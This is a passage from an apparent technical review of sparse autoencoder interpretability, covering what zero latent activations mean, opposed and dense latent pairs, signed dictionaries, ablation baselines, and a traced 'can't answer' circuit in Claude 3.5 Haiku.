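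Reducing the reconstruction error doesn't necessarily help. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations found that skip transcoders for GPT-2 had lower error than ordinary ones but no better replacement scores. A skip transcoder's linear connection can carry errors forward from earlier layers, which improves the reconstruction without explaining where those errors came from. The review also reports that there are often too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits.

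### What silent latents can leave out

An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how badly the latents can miss what a model represents. In a message with scrambled letters and mixed-up capitals, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware that searches for passwords, and it refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the latents associated with refusal got their input.

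The model's refusal strongly suggests that it had identified the meaning of the request, but someone who looked only for active malware latents on those words could easily have concluded that it hadn't. The relevant information was probably in the reconstruction error, which the latents don't capture. Scrambled text is unusual, and Ameisen and colleagues expected their dictionary to do poorly on it, but unusual inputs are often the ones safety researchers most want to understand.

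An incomplete dictionary weakens the evidence from a zero even when its latents are fairly reliable. If a feature has a 50% chance of being present and the dictionary has a latent for it with a recall of 0.88, a zero from that latent lowers the chance to about 11%. If there is only a 70% chance that the dictionary has such a latent, the feature has a 38% chance of going undetected when it is present, and finding no active latent for it lowers the 50% chance only to about 28%.

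Checking a larger dictionary is of limited help because it may well miss what the smaller one missed. Engels and colleagues found that small and large SAEs tend to have their biggest errors on the same tokens. A more direct check is to train a probe for the feature on the original activations, then measure how much of the probe's signal comes from the reconstruction error. If most of it does, the feature can be present and easy to read while every latent that should track it is at zero.

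## Negative directions and opposed pairs of latents

A latent can also be zero because the activation points opposite to the latent's direction. Every direction in activation space has an opposite, and a latent that can't go below zero can represent only one of the two.

Suppose three tokens have components of −3, 0 and 3 along a line. One latent points in the positive direction and another in the negative direction, both with an encoder bias of 0 and a threshold of 1.

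| Component along the line | Upward latent | Downward latent |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The upward latent is zero for both −3 and 0, so a zero could mean either that the activation has no component along the line or that it has a large one in the opposite direction. If the dictionary has no downward latent, the −3 stays in the reconstruction error unless other latents combine to reconstruct it.

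In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found zeros of this kind in a small artificial network whose true features are all known. The network stores 22 features in eight dimensions, partly by pointing pairs of features in opposite directions. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring the sign. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In five of the opposed pairs that Bal studied, zeroing the latent matched to one of the features had exactly zero effect, although steering the network with the same latent worked well. The features occur independently, so absorption can't explain these zeros. Checking the sign of each match would catch them, but researchers often ignore the sign when they score matches.

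### Latents that come in pairs

SAEs trained on language models often cover both sides of a line with two latents. To find such pairs, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, gave each latent i an antipodality score:

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here e is an encoder direction, d is a decoder direction, and cos is cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions. If a latent's best partner has an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two near-copies of the same latent would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues found that scores approached 1 only when both similarities were close to −1.

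Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Sun and colleagues saw the same trend in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and in a TopK SAE for GPT-2, so the trend isn't specific to one thresholding rule.

### When one latent is enough

A single latent can cover a whole line if the decoder bias is at one end of it. With the bias at −3, an upward latent with values of 0, 3 and 6 reconstructs the three tokens perfectly. Two opposed latents with the bias at 0 do too, so the choice between the two solutions depends on the sparsity penalty. The usual penalty grows with the sum of the latents' values, and the average sum depends on how common each token is.

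| Share of tokens at −3, 0 and 3 | One latent, bias at −3 | Two latents, bias at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.90 | 2.70 |

The two solutions have the same loss when exactly half the tokens are at −3. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives this threshold for any one-dimensional data when the penalty is small. The best dictionary uses one latent if the data are at their minimum more than half the time, and two opposed latents otherwise.

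The total penalty is proportional to the summed distance between the data and the bias, so it is smallest when the bias is at the median. If most of the data sit at one end of the line, the median is there too, and the rest lie on one side of it. Otherwise, data lie on both sides, and each side needs a latent.

A third latent never helps, even when the data has a cluster of unusually high values, because two latents pointing the same way would have to supply the same total as one. When Dorrell trained ten latents on one-dimensional data, only two were ever active.

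The result doesn't transfer directly to real dictionaries. A language model's activations vary along many lines at once, with one bias vector for all of them, and JumpReLU and TopK SAEs don't usually penalise the sum of the latents' values. Still, the result plausibly explains why the pairs are concentrated among dense latents. In the one-latent solution, a latent value of zero represents −3, the most common position on the line, and a token with no component along the line has a latent value of 3.

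### Each usually silent, both rarely

Since the bias is at the median, no more than half of the data can lie on either side of it. Each latent in a pair is therefore zero at least half the time, which makes zero its most common value. How often each latent is zero is a poor indicator of how often both are zero at once.

Suppose the component along a line follows a normal distribution centred on the bias, with a standard deviation of 5. One latent is active when the component is more than 0.5 above the centre, and the other when it is more than 0.5 below. Each latent is zero on 54% of tokens, but both are zero on only 8%, compared with 29% if they were independent. When one latent is zero, the other is active 85% of the time.

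The effect is weaker for less dense pairs. Two latents that are each active on 30% of tokens, and never together, are both zero on the other 40%. So a dense latent can be zero on most tokens, as the argument for zero as a default requires, and its zero can still often mean that the activation lies in the opposite direction. A researcher who checks only one latent in the pair will miss this.

### Zeroing one latent or removing the line

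Ablating one member of a pair doesn't remove the information on the line. The table shows the effect on the three tokens, assuming they are equally common and the latents reconstruct them perfectly. Each latent then has a mean activation of 1.

| Intervention | Token at −3 | Token at 0 | Token at 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Upward latent set to zero | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
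| Upward latent set to its mean | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both latents set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both latents set to their means | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing the upward latent makes the token at 3 look neutral and leaves the token at −3 unchanged, which shifts the average towards the downward side. If later layers use the line as a scale, the ablation shows the effect of removing half of it. Only the last two interventions make the tokens indistinguishable. Those two interventions give the same result because the data are balanced around the bias, so the two means cancel.

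Sun and colleagues removed whole lines more directly, by setting the activation's component along a latent's decoder direction to that of the decoder bias. They tested only one latent from each pair because both define the same line. Their method removes more than zeroing both latents. Suppose the component is 3 above the bias, of which the upward latent supplies 2.6, another latent with an overlapping direction supplies 0.3, and the reconstruction error supplies 0.1. Zeroing the pair would remove only the 2.6, leaving 0.4 that their method also removes.

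At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removing one such line changed the model's uncertainty about the next token far more than removing the lines of randomly chosen latents. Removing the line is probably the better test of what a dense pair's direction does, but it can't separate the pair's contribution from that of any other latents that overlap with the line.

### Are opposed latents a training failure?

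Gao and colleagues noticed opposed latents earlier, among the ten densest in their SAEs for GPT-2 small. One latent, active on about 30% of tokens, responded most strongly to the first token of a text, and another, active on about 20%, responded to repetitive text. Each always seemed to have an opposite, and the less dense latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs are symptoms of optimisation failure, in which the second latent cancels spurious activations of the first.

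Two latents can cancel each other only if they fire on the same tokens, whereas in Dorrell's solution they fire on different tokens. The encoder directions help distinguish these cases, because latents that cancel should respond to similar activations. Sun and colleagues found that the encoder directions were nearly opposite, as the decoder directions were, so whatever raises one latent's pre-activation lowers the other's. This fits Dorrell's solution much better than cancelling. Gao and colleagues mention only the decoder directions, so some of their pairs may be of a different kind.

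Sun and colleagues also retrained SAEs after removing the directions of all the dense latents from the activations. The new SAEs learned far fewer dense latents, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of sparser latents had no such effect. This is good evidence that the density comes from the network's activations. It is weaker evidence about the pairing, because removing a direction also removes its opposite, which would eliminate a cancelling latent along with the latent it cancels.

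A steering experiment gives better evidence that both members can be meaningful. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, the active member of a pair often changes when the topic of a text changes. Sun and colleagues collected phrases from a text on which each member had fired, let the model continue the text, and asked another language model which set of phrases the continuation resembled. They then removed the activation's component along the pair's shared line and steered the model towards one member. Without the removal, a partner active at 4 would reduce a push of 6 to 2.

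For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's verdict were in the intended direction. But the latents' meanings were specific to each text. For the pairs that steered best, the judge was unsure in about 2–5% of cases when it saw phrases from the same text, and in 53–80% with phrases from other texts. Someone who examines activations across many documents, as Gao and colleagues did, could easily find such a latent uninterpretable.

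So optimisation failure is unlikely to explain most of the pairs, although it may explain some. Sun and colleagues could account for fewer than half of the dense latents they examined, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

### Letting a latent go negative

If non-negativity causes the split, dictionaries could allow negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that non-negative SAEs either split an axis such as male–female into two latents or lose one side of it. Their design keeps the k pre-activations furthest from zero, along with their signs. If k is 2 and the pre-activations are 4, −6, 1 and −0.5, TopK outputs 4, 0, 1 and 0, while AbsTopK outputs 4, −6, 0 and 0. One AbsTopK latent was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

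Zhu and colleagues trained SAEs on four language models and found that AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. They also used latents to steer models towards safer answers, and measured the effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, steering with AbsTopK lowered the MMLU score from 52.2 to 51.3, while steering with TopK lowered it to 49.1. AbsTopK and TopK had nearly the same safety scores, at 70.2 and 69.8.

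The improvement in reconstruction didn't replicate on real activations. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained both designs with the same recipe, using 4,096 latents with 40 active at a time.

| Data | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, independent directions | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| Artificial, clustered directions | 0.357 | 0.303 |
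| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| DINOv2, an image model | 0.217 | 0.235 |

Features in the artificial data were positive and negative equally often, so a signed dictionary should do well on that data. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the conflict with the earlier results. The reason could also be that most features in real networks are one-sided. A strongly negative pre-activation would then often be a side effect of overlap with other features, and AbsTopK would use one of its k places for it.

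AbsTopK made the zeros more reproducible on Pythia-160M. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs from different random seeds and compared which latents were active on the same activations. Their overlap scores imply that two TopK dictionaries shared about 23 of the 40 active latents, while two AbsTopK dictionaries shared about 31. On the image model, the overlap was almost equal for the two designs.

### What zero means when a latent has two sides

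A signed latent has a dead zone around zero instead of a threshold on one side. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) train the two edges of this zone separately for each latent. If the edges are at −1 and 1, components of −0.7 and 0.4 both become zero, while −3 remains −3. A zero rules out a large component in either direction, so it is more informative than a non-negative latent's zero.

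Zero can also be a better baseline when latents are signed. If a signed latent is −3 on 20% of tokens, 3 on another 20% and zero on the rest, its mean is exactly zero even though it is active on 40% of tokens, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. This advantage depends on the positive and negative values balancing, so a signed latent that is nearly always positive when active doesn't have it.

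It is less clear what zero means for features. If a latent's two sides are "man" and "woman", zero could mean that gender is absent or that the evidence for each is equally strong. Most signed latents don't seem to pair opposites like this. In a blinded audit, Wieciech and colleagues rarely found latents whose two sides were opposites that anyone could name. Yet the share of latents used often enough on both sides to measure ranged from 4% to 77%, depending on the model, the layer output and the dictionary's width. Many of these latents may therefore combine two unrelated features, much like the opposed features in Bal's artificial network. In that case, zero means that neither feature is present, and the latent is more like two ordinary latents sharing a direction than a single scale.

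Wieciech and colleagues found that moving one signed latent up or down had opposite effects on the model, so its two sides do work together as a control. Pairs of non-negative latents that seemed to be opposites didn't behave this way. Two latents are therefore not necessarily halves of one variable just because their meanings seem opposed.

Nelson and colleagues suggest that zeroing latents may work better in TopK than in AbsTopK because a zero in TopK clearly means "absence". In a test that removes an unwanted correlation by zeroing latents, TopK scored 0.381 and AbsTopK 0.330. TopK also beat AbsTopK in another test based on zeroing, but two other signed designs did as well as TopK, so signed latents don't always make zeroing less effective.

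### Pushing a latent below zero

Researchers can set even an ordinary latent to a negative value. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) did this in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. They replaced a chosen latent's value with a fixed negative number whenever it was active, and otherwise left it at zero.

Their main example is a latent in gemma-2b-it that responds to text about evolution and natural selection, with a maximum activation of 10.88. They tested it on a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99.

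| Value given to the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | The correct answer becomes less likely |
| −18 to −20 | A wrong answer has a probability above 0.99 |

Farrell and colleagues conclude that zeroing is ineffective and negative values are necessary. This may seem to imply that zero is only a midpoint for this latent and that the network's true "off" state lies below it.

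The experiment doesn't establish that. On a token where the latent is at 10, zeroing moves the activation by 10 and clamping to −20 moves it by 30, so the larger effect could come from the larger push. To check whether the direction mattered, Farrell and colleagues kept the same trigger but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions worked much less well and did more damage to the model's general predictions. In gemma-2b-it, the model in the bat example, they reduced the number of correct answers just as well.

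The model became almost certain of a particular wrong answer, whereas a model that had merely lost some knowledge should spread its probability over the four options. This looks more like what Li and Janson call spoofing. Zeroing may also have failed for the ordinary reason that other latents or the reconstruction error carry the same knowledge.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argues for clamping as an unlearning method. But a clamp can be useful without showing anything about the latent's natural range, because setting a latent to a negative value can affect later layers even if the network never produces such a value itself.

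A more direct test would measure how far ordinary activations extend on the negative side of the latent's direction. They extend far for a dense antipodal pair, because the negative values are the partner's activations. If a latent has no partner, the network may never reach −20 on its own.

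## Latents that fire on many tokens or weakly on most

A latent's density counts every value above zero equally, so it doesn't distinguish a latent that is strongly active on most tokens from one that is weakly active on most tokens. The choice of baseline matters in different places for these two kinds of latent.

### How often and how strongly

Suppose a latent has the value 0.2 on 90% of tokens, 8 on 1% and 0 on the other 9%. Its density is 91% and its mean is 0.26.

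| Token | Share of tokens | Change under zero ablation | Change under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, latent at 8 | 1% | −8 | −7.74 |
| Ordinary, latent at 0.2 | 90% | −0.2 | +0.06 |
| Silent, latent at 0 | 9% | 0 | +0.26 |

The two baselines nearly agree on tokens where the latent fires strongly, as they do for a rare latent, but they change the activation in opposite directions on ordinary tokens, where the latent is barely on. Zero ablation changes it by only 0.2 on ordinary tokens, but there are 90 times as many of these as tokens where the change is 8. Ordinary tokens account for 69% of the average effect of zero ablation if later layers respond in proportion to the change, and about 5% if they respond in proportion to its square.

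A latent that is at 8 on 91% of tokens and at 0 on the rest has the same density, but its mean is 7.28. On an active token, zero ablation subtracts 8 and mean ablation subtracts 0.72. A researcher therefore can't tell from density alone whether the baseline matters.

The thresholding rule can determine whether a latent like the one in the table appears. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a direction whose pre-activation is low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU keeps the small positive values. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.2 would set them to zero, but it would also reduce the 8 to 7.8. A JumpReLU threshold of 1 sets them to zero and leaves the 8 unchanged. The latent's density then drops from 91% to 1%, although the network has not changed.

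TopK has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues used simple text patterns to describe when latents fire. These patterns caught over 1.5 times as many of the activations in TopK SAEs as in ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

### Do weak activations mean the same as strong ones?

Weak activations can carry information, so cutting them off can lose some. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this with TopK SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. A judge sees five snippets of text, four of which activate a latent at about the same strength, and has to pick the one that doesn't activate it. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers themselves averaged 65%, and 78% when the activations were among the strongest. Accuracy was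 up to 20 points lower for the weakest tenth of activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest tenth.

In a second test, all five snippets activate the latent, but one does so at a different strength, and a language model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, has to pick it out. If the latent only detects whether something is present, the snippets should look alike and the judge should do no better than chance. The judge picked out a weak snippet among four of the strongest 51% of the time. With a strong snippet among weak ones, its accuracy was never better than chance and sometimes fell to about 13%.

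If activation strength simply measured intensity, a strong snippet should have stood out among weak ones, just as a weak one does among strong ones. A likely explanation is that the strongest snippets share something specific that a weak one lacks, while the weak ones have too little in common for a strong one to stand out. A weak activation would then mean that the text matches the latent's meaning more loosely, rather than that it expresses the same meaning less intensely.

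Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more pessimistic, and list small activations that don't seem interpretable as one flaw of SAEs. That is probably too pessimistic for the clearest latents. But Paulo and Belrose's SAEs keep only 32 latents per token, so even their weakest activations were larger than those of thousands of other latents. The small activations that a ReLU lets through, such as 0.2, could well be harder to interpret.

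Reading zero as "absent" naturally suggests reading any value above zero as "present". *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which proposes statistical tests on text that use latents, ignores activation strength by default because researchers don't understand it well. If we did the same for each token with the latent in the table, we would treat activations of 0.2 and 8 alike, and about 99% of the tokens we counted as "present" would be ordinary ones.

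### Which dictionaries have dense latents?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs, each with about 131,000 latents, on Gemma 2 9B. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a latent is active and another determines its value. The JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than the Gated SAEs did. The Gated SAEs had about as many latents active on over 1% of tokens as the JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more in the less sparse dictionaries.

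Even in the least sparse dictionaries, fewer than 0.06% of latents exceeded the 10% limit, which is at most 79 latents. If there were 79, they would still make up at least 8 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token.

There is less evidence on latents active on more than half of tokens. Sun and colleagues cite earlier reports of them from studies of TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, whereas Dorrell writes that dense latents are never active on more than 50% of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues didn't count them separately. Gao and colleagues saw many extremely dense latents when they kept 512 of only 2,048 latents active per token, which already makes the average density 25%.

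TopK and JumpReLU could produce such latents, perhaps because they limit or penalize the number of active latents rather than their values. A penalty on the values pulls the decoder bias to the median, which keeps each side of a line from being in use on more than half of tokens. A limit or penalty on the number doesn't do this. Whether one latent is active on every token or two opposed latents alternate, one latent is active per token, so the training objective is the same for both, at least for a single line considered alone.

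### Penalising frequency

Smith and colleagues noticed that the usual JumpReLU penalty also does not depend on how activity is spread across latents. Averaged over many tokens, it is proportional to the sum of the latents' densities. Two latents at 5% receive the same total penalty as one at 9.9% and another at 0.1%, so a dense latent remains if it reduces the reconstruction error enough.

They added a second term that grows with the square of the density. Leaving out constants, one can write the penalty on a latent with density p as

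p + p²/s

where s sets the density at which the second term catches up with the first. If s is 0.1, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens pays 1% more than before, while one active on 50% pays six times as much.

These SAEs were trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most latents that fired on more than about 10% of tokens and barely changed the density of the others. It made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0, though the SAEs still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

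The effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the latents' scores. If every latent counted equally, a dictionary could score very well with thousands of latents that each detect one pair of words, plus a few dense, unreadable latents that do all the remaining reconstruction. Smith and colleagues therefore weighted each latent's score by how often it is active. On that measure, their SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

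They aren't sure that this is progress, because the penalty may just break dense latents into several sparser ones that are no easier to interpret. With s at 0.1, splitting a latent that fires on 50% of tokens into five that divide those tokens equally lowers the total penalty from 3.0 to 1.0. Each of the five is zero on 90% of tokens, so zero looks like its natural default, but the direction they share is still in use on half of all tokens.

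A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the report that describes this method, similarly objected that if dense latents are the axes of something the network uses on most tokens, splitting them makes the dictionary less faithful to the network, even if interpretability scores rise.

### Dense directions in the network

Sun and colleagues set the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B to zero within the subspace that the dense latents span, meaning everything one can build by combining their directions. When they retrained the dictionary on the remaining activations, few dense latents formed, which suggests that the network itself has directions that are active on many tokens. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

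The control experiment removed the directions of an equal number of sparser latents, but this probably removed less of the activations' variance. Still, longer training doesn't get rid of dense latents, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Whether a latent is zero on a given token therefore depends partly on the seed. Suppose the subspace has two dimensions and an activation is at (3, 0). In a dictionary with latents along the two axes, their values are 3 and 0. If another dictionary's latents are turned 45 degrees clockwise from the axes, both values are about 2.1, so neither latent is zero.

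Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents they could explain into six classes. They chose the cut-offs for these classes partly for illustration, and some latents fit more than one class.

| What the latent tracks | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break or the last full stop | Text position in all layers, the others mostly before layer 10 |
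| The current topic | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| The model's uncertainty | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the next token | Last layers |
| The next token's initial letter | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | Last layer |
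| Part of speech | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with a score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | Early layers |
| The first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One opposed pair |

### What would "no position" be?

"Absent" has a clear meaning for some of these classes. One latent for the letter R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. When its activation is zero, it isn't pushing the model towards words that begin with R.

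Position is different because every token has one, so no value of a latent that tracks position means "no position". Suppose such a latent starts at 10 at the beginning of a 1,000-token text, falls steadily to 0 at token 500 and stays there. Its mean is 2.5. At token 100, zero ablation changes its value from 8 to 0, which it normally has from token 500 onwards, and mean ablation changes it to 2.5, which it normally has at token 375. Both interventions give the model a false position, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

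To look for position latents, Sun and colleagues measured the activation's component along each decoder direction rather than relying on the latents' zeros. They suspected that the direction carries position whether or not the latent passes its threshold. If they are right, a position latent can be zero on several tokens even though the network still represents differences between them.

### Changing the model's confidence

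The uncertainty latents made up about 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, but only 0.4% of all latents met the test for this class. To check whether they affect the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues set the activation's component along each direction to that of the decoder bias, rather than to zero. They then measured entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

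These two baselines can differ greatly because the decoder bias points along some of the dense latents' directions. The difference also matters because the model normalises activations, dividing each one by its overall size. Suppose an activation has a component of 36 along one of these directions, 30 of it from the decoder bias, and the rest of the vector has a length of 48. The total length is then 60.

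| Component set to | Length of the vector | Increase in everything else after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (unchanged) | 60 | 0% |
| 30 (decoder bias) | 56.6 | 6% |
| 0 | 48 | 25% |

Setting the whole component to zero would enlarge everything else by a quarter, mostly by removing a constant present on every token. With a perfect reconstruction, setting the latent to zero would leave the bias in place, so in this case zero is a much better baseline for the latent than for the activation.

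Removing the most influential direction, latent 14325's, made the model more confident, but the effect shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor at its original value. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction to regulate its confidence through normalisation. Removing the directions of some other latents in this class had almost no effect, so passing the test for the class doesn't guarantee that a latent has this role.

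### One direction that dominates the rest

In the models Delisle and Tan studied, a few enormous values at particular tokens, called massive activations, put most of the variance along the first principal component. Zeroing a latent that helps reconstruct this direction can do damage just because the latent no longer cancels the contributions of other latents.

Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero, measured how much the loss rose, and averaged the 50 largest increases. They then repeated the ranking without the latents whose squared cosine similarity with the first principal component was at least 0.01, which excluded 0.7–3.9% of the latents. The last column shows the share of the top 50 latents with a close match in an SAE trained from another seed.

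| Model | Average effect of the top 50, in nats | After the exclusion | Share with a match, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0966 | 0.0130 | 5.5%, 77.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.1101 | 0.0181 | 6.0%, 95.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0536 | 0.0064 | 6.0%, 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0165 | 0.0070 | 39.5%, 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0180 | 0.0152 | 92.0%, 92.0% |

For GPT-2, the average effect falls from about a 10% rise in perplexity to about 1.3%. Some fall is inevitable after dropping latents from the top of a ranking. It is more convincing that most of the latents that replace the excluded ones reappear in other SAEs, which suggests that their importance depends more on the model than on one training run.

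Mean ablation doesn't solve the problem. In GPT-2, only 4% of the top 50 it selected had a match. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive value with another positive value of the same latent and left zeros alone, the share rose to 83%. The problem in GPT-2 therefore seems to come largely from moving latents out of their normal active range. The same method reached only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so setting latents to zero isn't the only cause.

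The dominant direction also affects when other latents are zero. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in each of the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were partly aligned with that direction. That leaves room for only about one other active latent, so nearly all the others are zero on those tokens whether or not their features are present.

Delisle and Tan selected these latents by direction rather than density, and some of them are rare. In Llama-3.1-8B they fire almost exclusively at the marker at the start of a text. Low density therefore doesn't guarantee that zero is a safe baseline.

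To fix this, they remove the first principal component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents with a match to between 73% and 99.5%. No latent then has to represent the dominant direction, so that direction no longer has an "off" state.

### Is there a principled cut-off?

A latent is usually called dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, but this limit is a convention. Sun and colleagues switched to 20% when they compared layers because the pattern was clearer. If a latent always has the same value when active, a 10% limit allows its mean activation to differ from zero by up to 10% of that value, and there is no reason to prefer this to 5% or 20%.

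A limit of one half is easier to justify, because a latent that is active on more than half of tokens no longer has a median of zero. But two latents that point in opposite directions and are each active on 45% of tokens both pass this test, although the line they share is in use on 90%. If a frequency penalty splits a dense latent into five, those five can pass in the same way. The limit makes sense only if researchers apply it to the share of tokens on which any latent along the same line is active.

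Dividing the latent's mean by its value on the token in question is a more useful way to choose between zero and the mean. For the latent that is usually at 0.2, this ratio is about 3% on strong tokens and 130% on ordinary ones. When the ratio is small, both baselines change the activation by nearly the same amount. When it passes 100%, zero lowers the activation and the mean raises it. Zero is a reasonable baseline for studying that latent's strong activations, even though its density is 91%, but a questionable one for measuring its average effect on all text.

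When every token has a value for a variable, a zero on a latent for it doesn't mean the variable is absent, however rarely the latent fires. This is as true of a position latent active on 5% of tokens as of one active on 50%, because the tokens on which it is zero also have positions.

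## When a latent's silence explains what the model does

Some latents are at zero because other latents suppress them, and their inactivity can partly explain the model's output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a cross-layer transcoder.

### The "can't answer" latents

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of a sports figure by that name. Without the chat format, the same model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing a sport is reasonable for a model trained to continue text, but its later training as a chat assistant discourages such guesses.

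Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the apology back through the model. Latents for sports raise the probability of naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" latents promotes an apology more strongly. This group gets input from latents that are active on all kinds of chat prompts and from latents for unfamiliar names. The unfamiliar-name latents get input from the tokens of the name and from a latent for first names in general, so they also seem to be active unless something turns them off.

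Michael Jordan's name activates latents for known entities and known answers, which have negative connections to the "can't answer" latents. Those latents are then weakly active or at zero, and the model outputs "Basketball". The table uses made-up numbers to show how this could work for one "can't answer" latent.

| Input to the latent | Batkin prompt | Jordan prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From the chat format | +6 | +6 |
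| From unfamiliar-name latents | +3 | 0 |
| From known-answer latents | 0 | −7 |
| Pre-activation | 9 | −1 |
| Value, with a threshold of 1 | 9 | 0 |

A latent for Polish surnames would also be at zero on the Jordan prompt, but only because nothing in the prompt activates it. The chat format pushes the "can't answer" latent to activate equally on the Jordan and Batkin prompts, but on the Jordan prompt something else cancels that push.

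The same mechanism may explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a researcher on this study, it declined. Several of the known-answer latents were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and none were active for Batson. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without having the answer, and recognition alone was enough to weaken the "can't answer" signal.

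### Testing the circuit

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the latents' values and looked at the effect on the output.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Known-answer latents turned up | A seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Batson | Known-answer latents turned up | A made-up answer |
| Jordan | Known-answer latents turned down | Sometimes words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
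| Karpathy | Known-answer latents turned down a long way | "Can't answer" latents rise, and eventually the model declines |
| Jordan | Unfamiliar-name latents turned up | No refusal |

The first four results fit the circuit, but the last one doesn't. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that they got interesting effects only with interventions that were very strong compared with the latents' own values on these prompts. They take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

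The interventions usually turn latents down by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which does more than remove their effect. In the example, setting the known-answer latents to zero would remove the −7 and leave the "can't answer" latent with a pre-activation of 6. Setting them to the negative of their value would turn the −7 into +7 and give 13, which is more than the Batkin prompt produces, because the known-answer latents would now excite the "can't answer" latent instead of suppressing it. The interventions are therefore good evidence that known-answer latents suppress "can't answer" latents, but weaker evidence that this suppression decided the answer on the original prompt.

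Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found related latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2025). They tested the model on basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some latents were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the latents for unknown names was active on invented players and on the film title "20 Angry Men".

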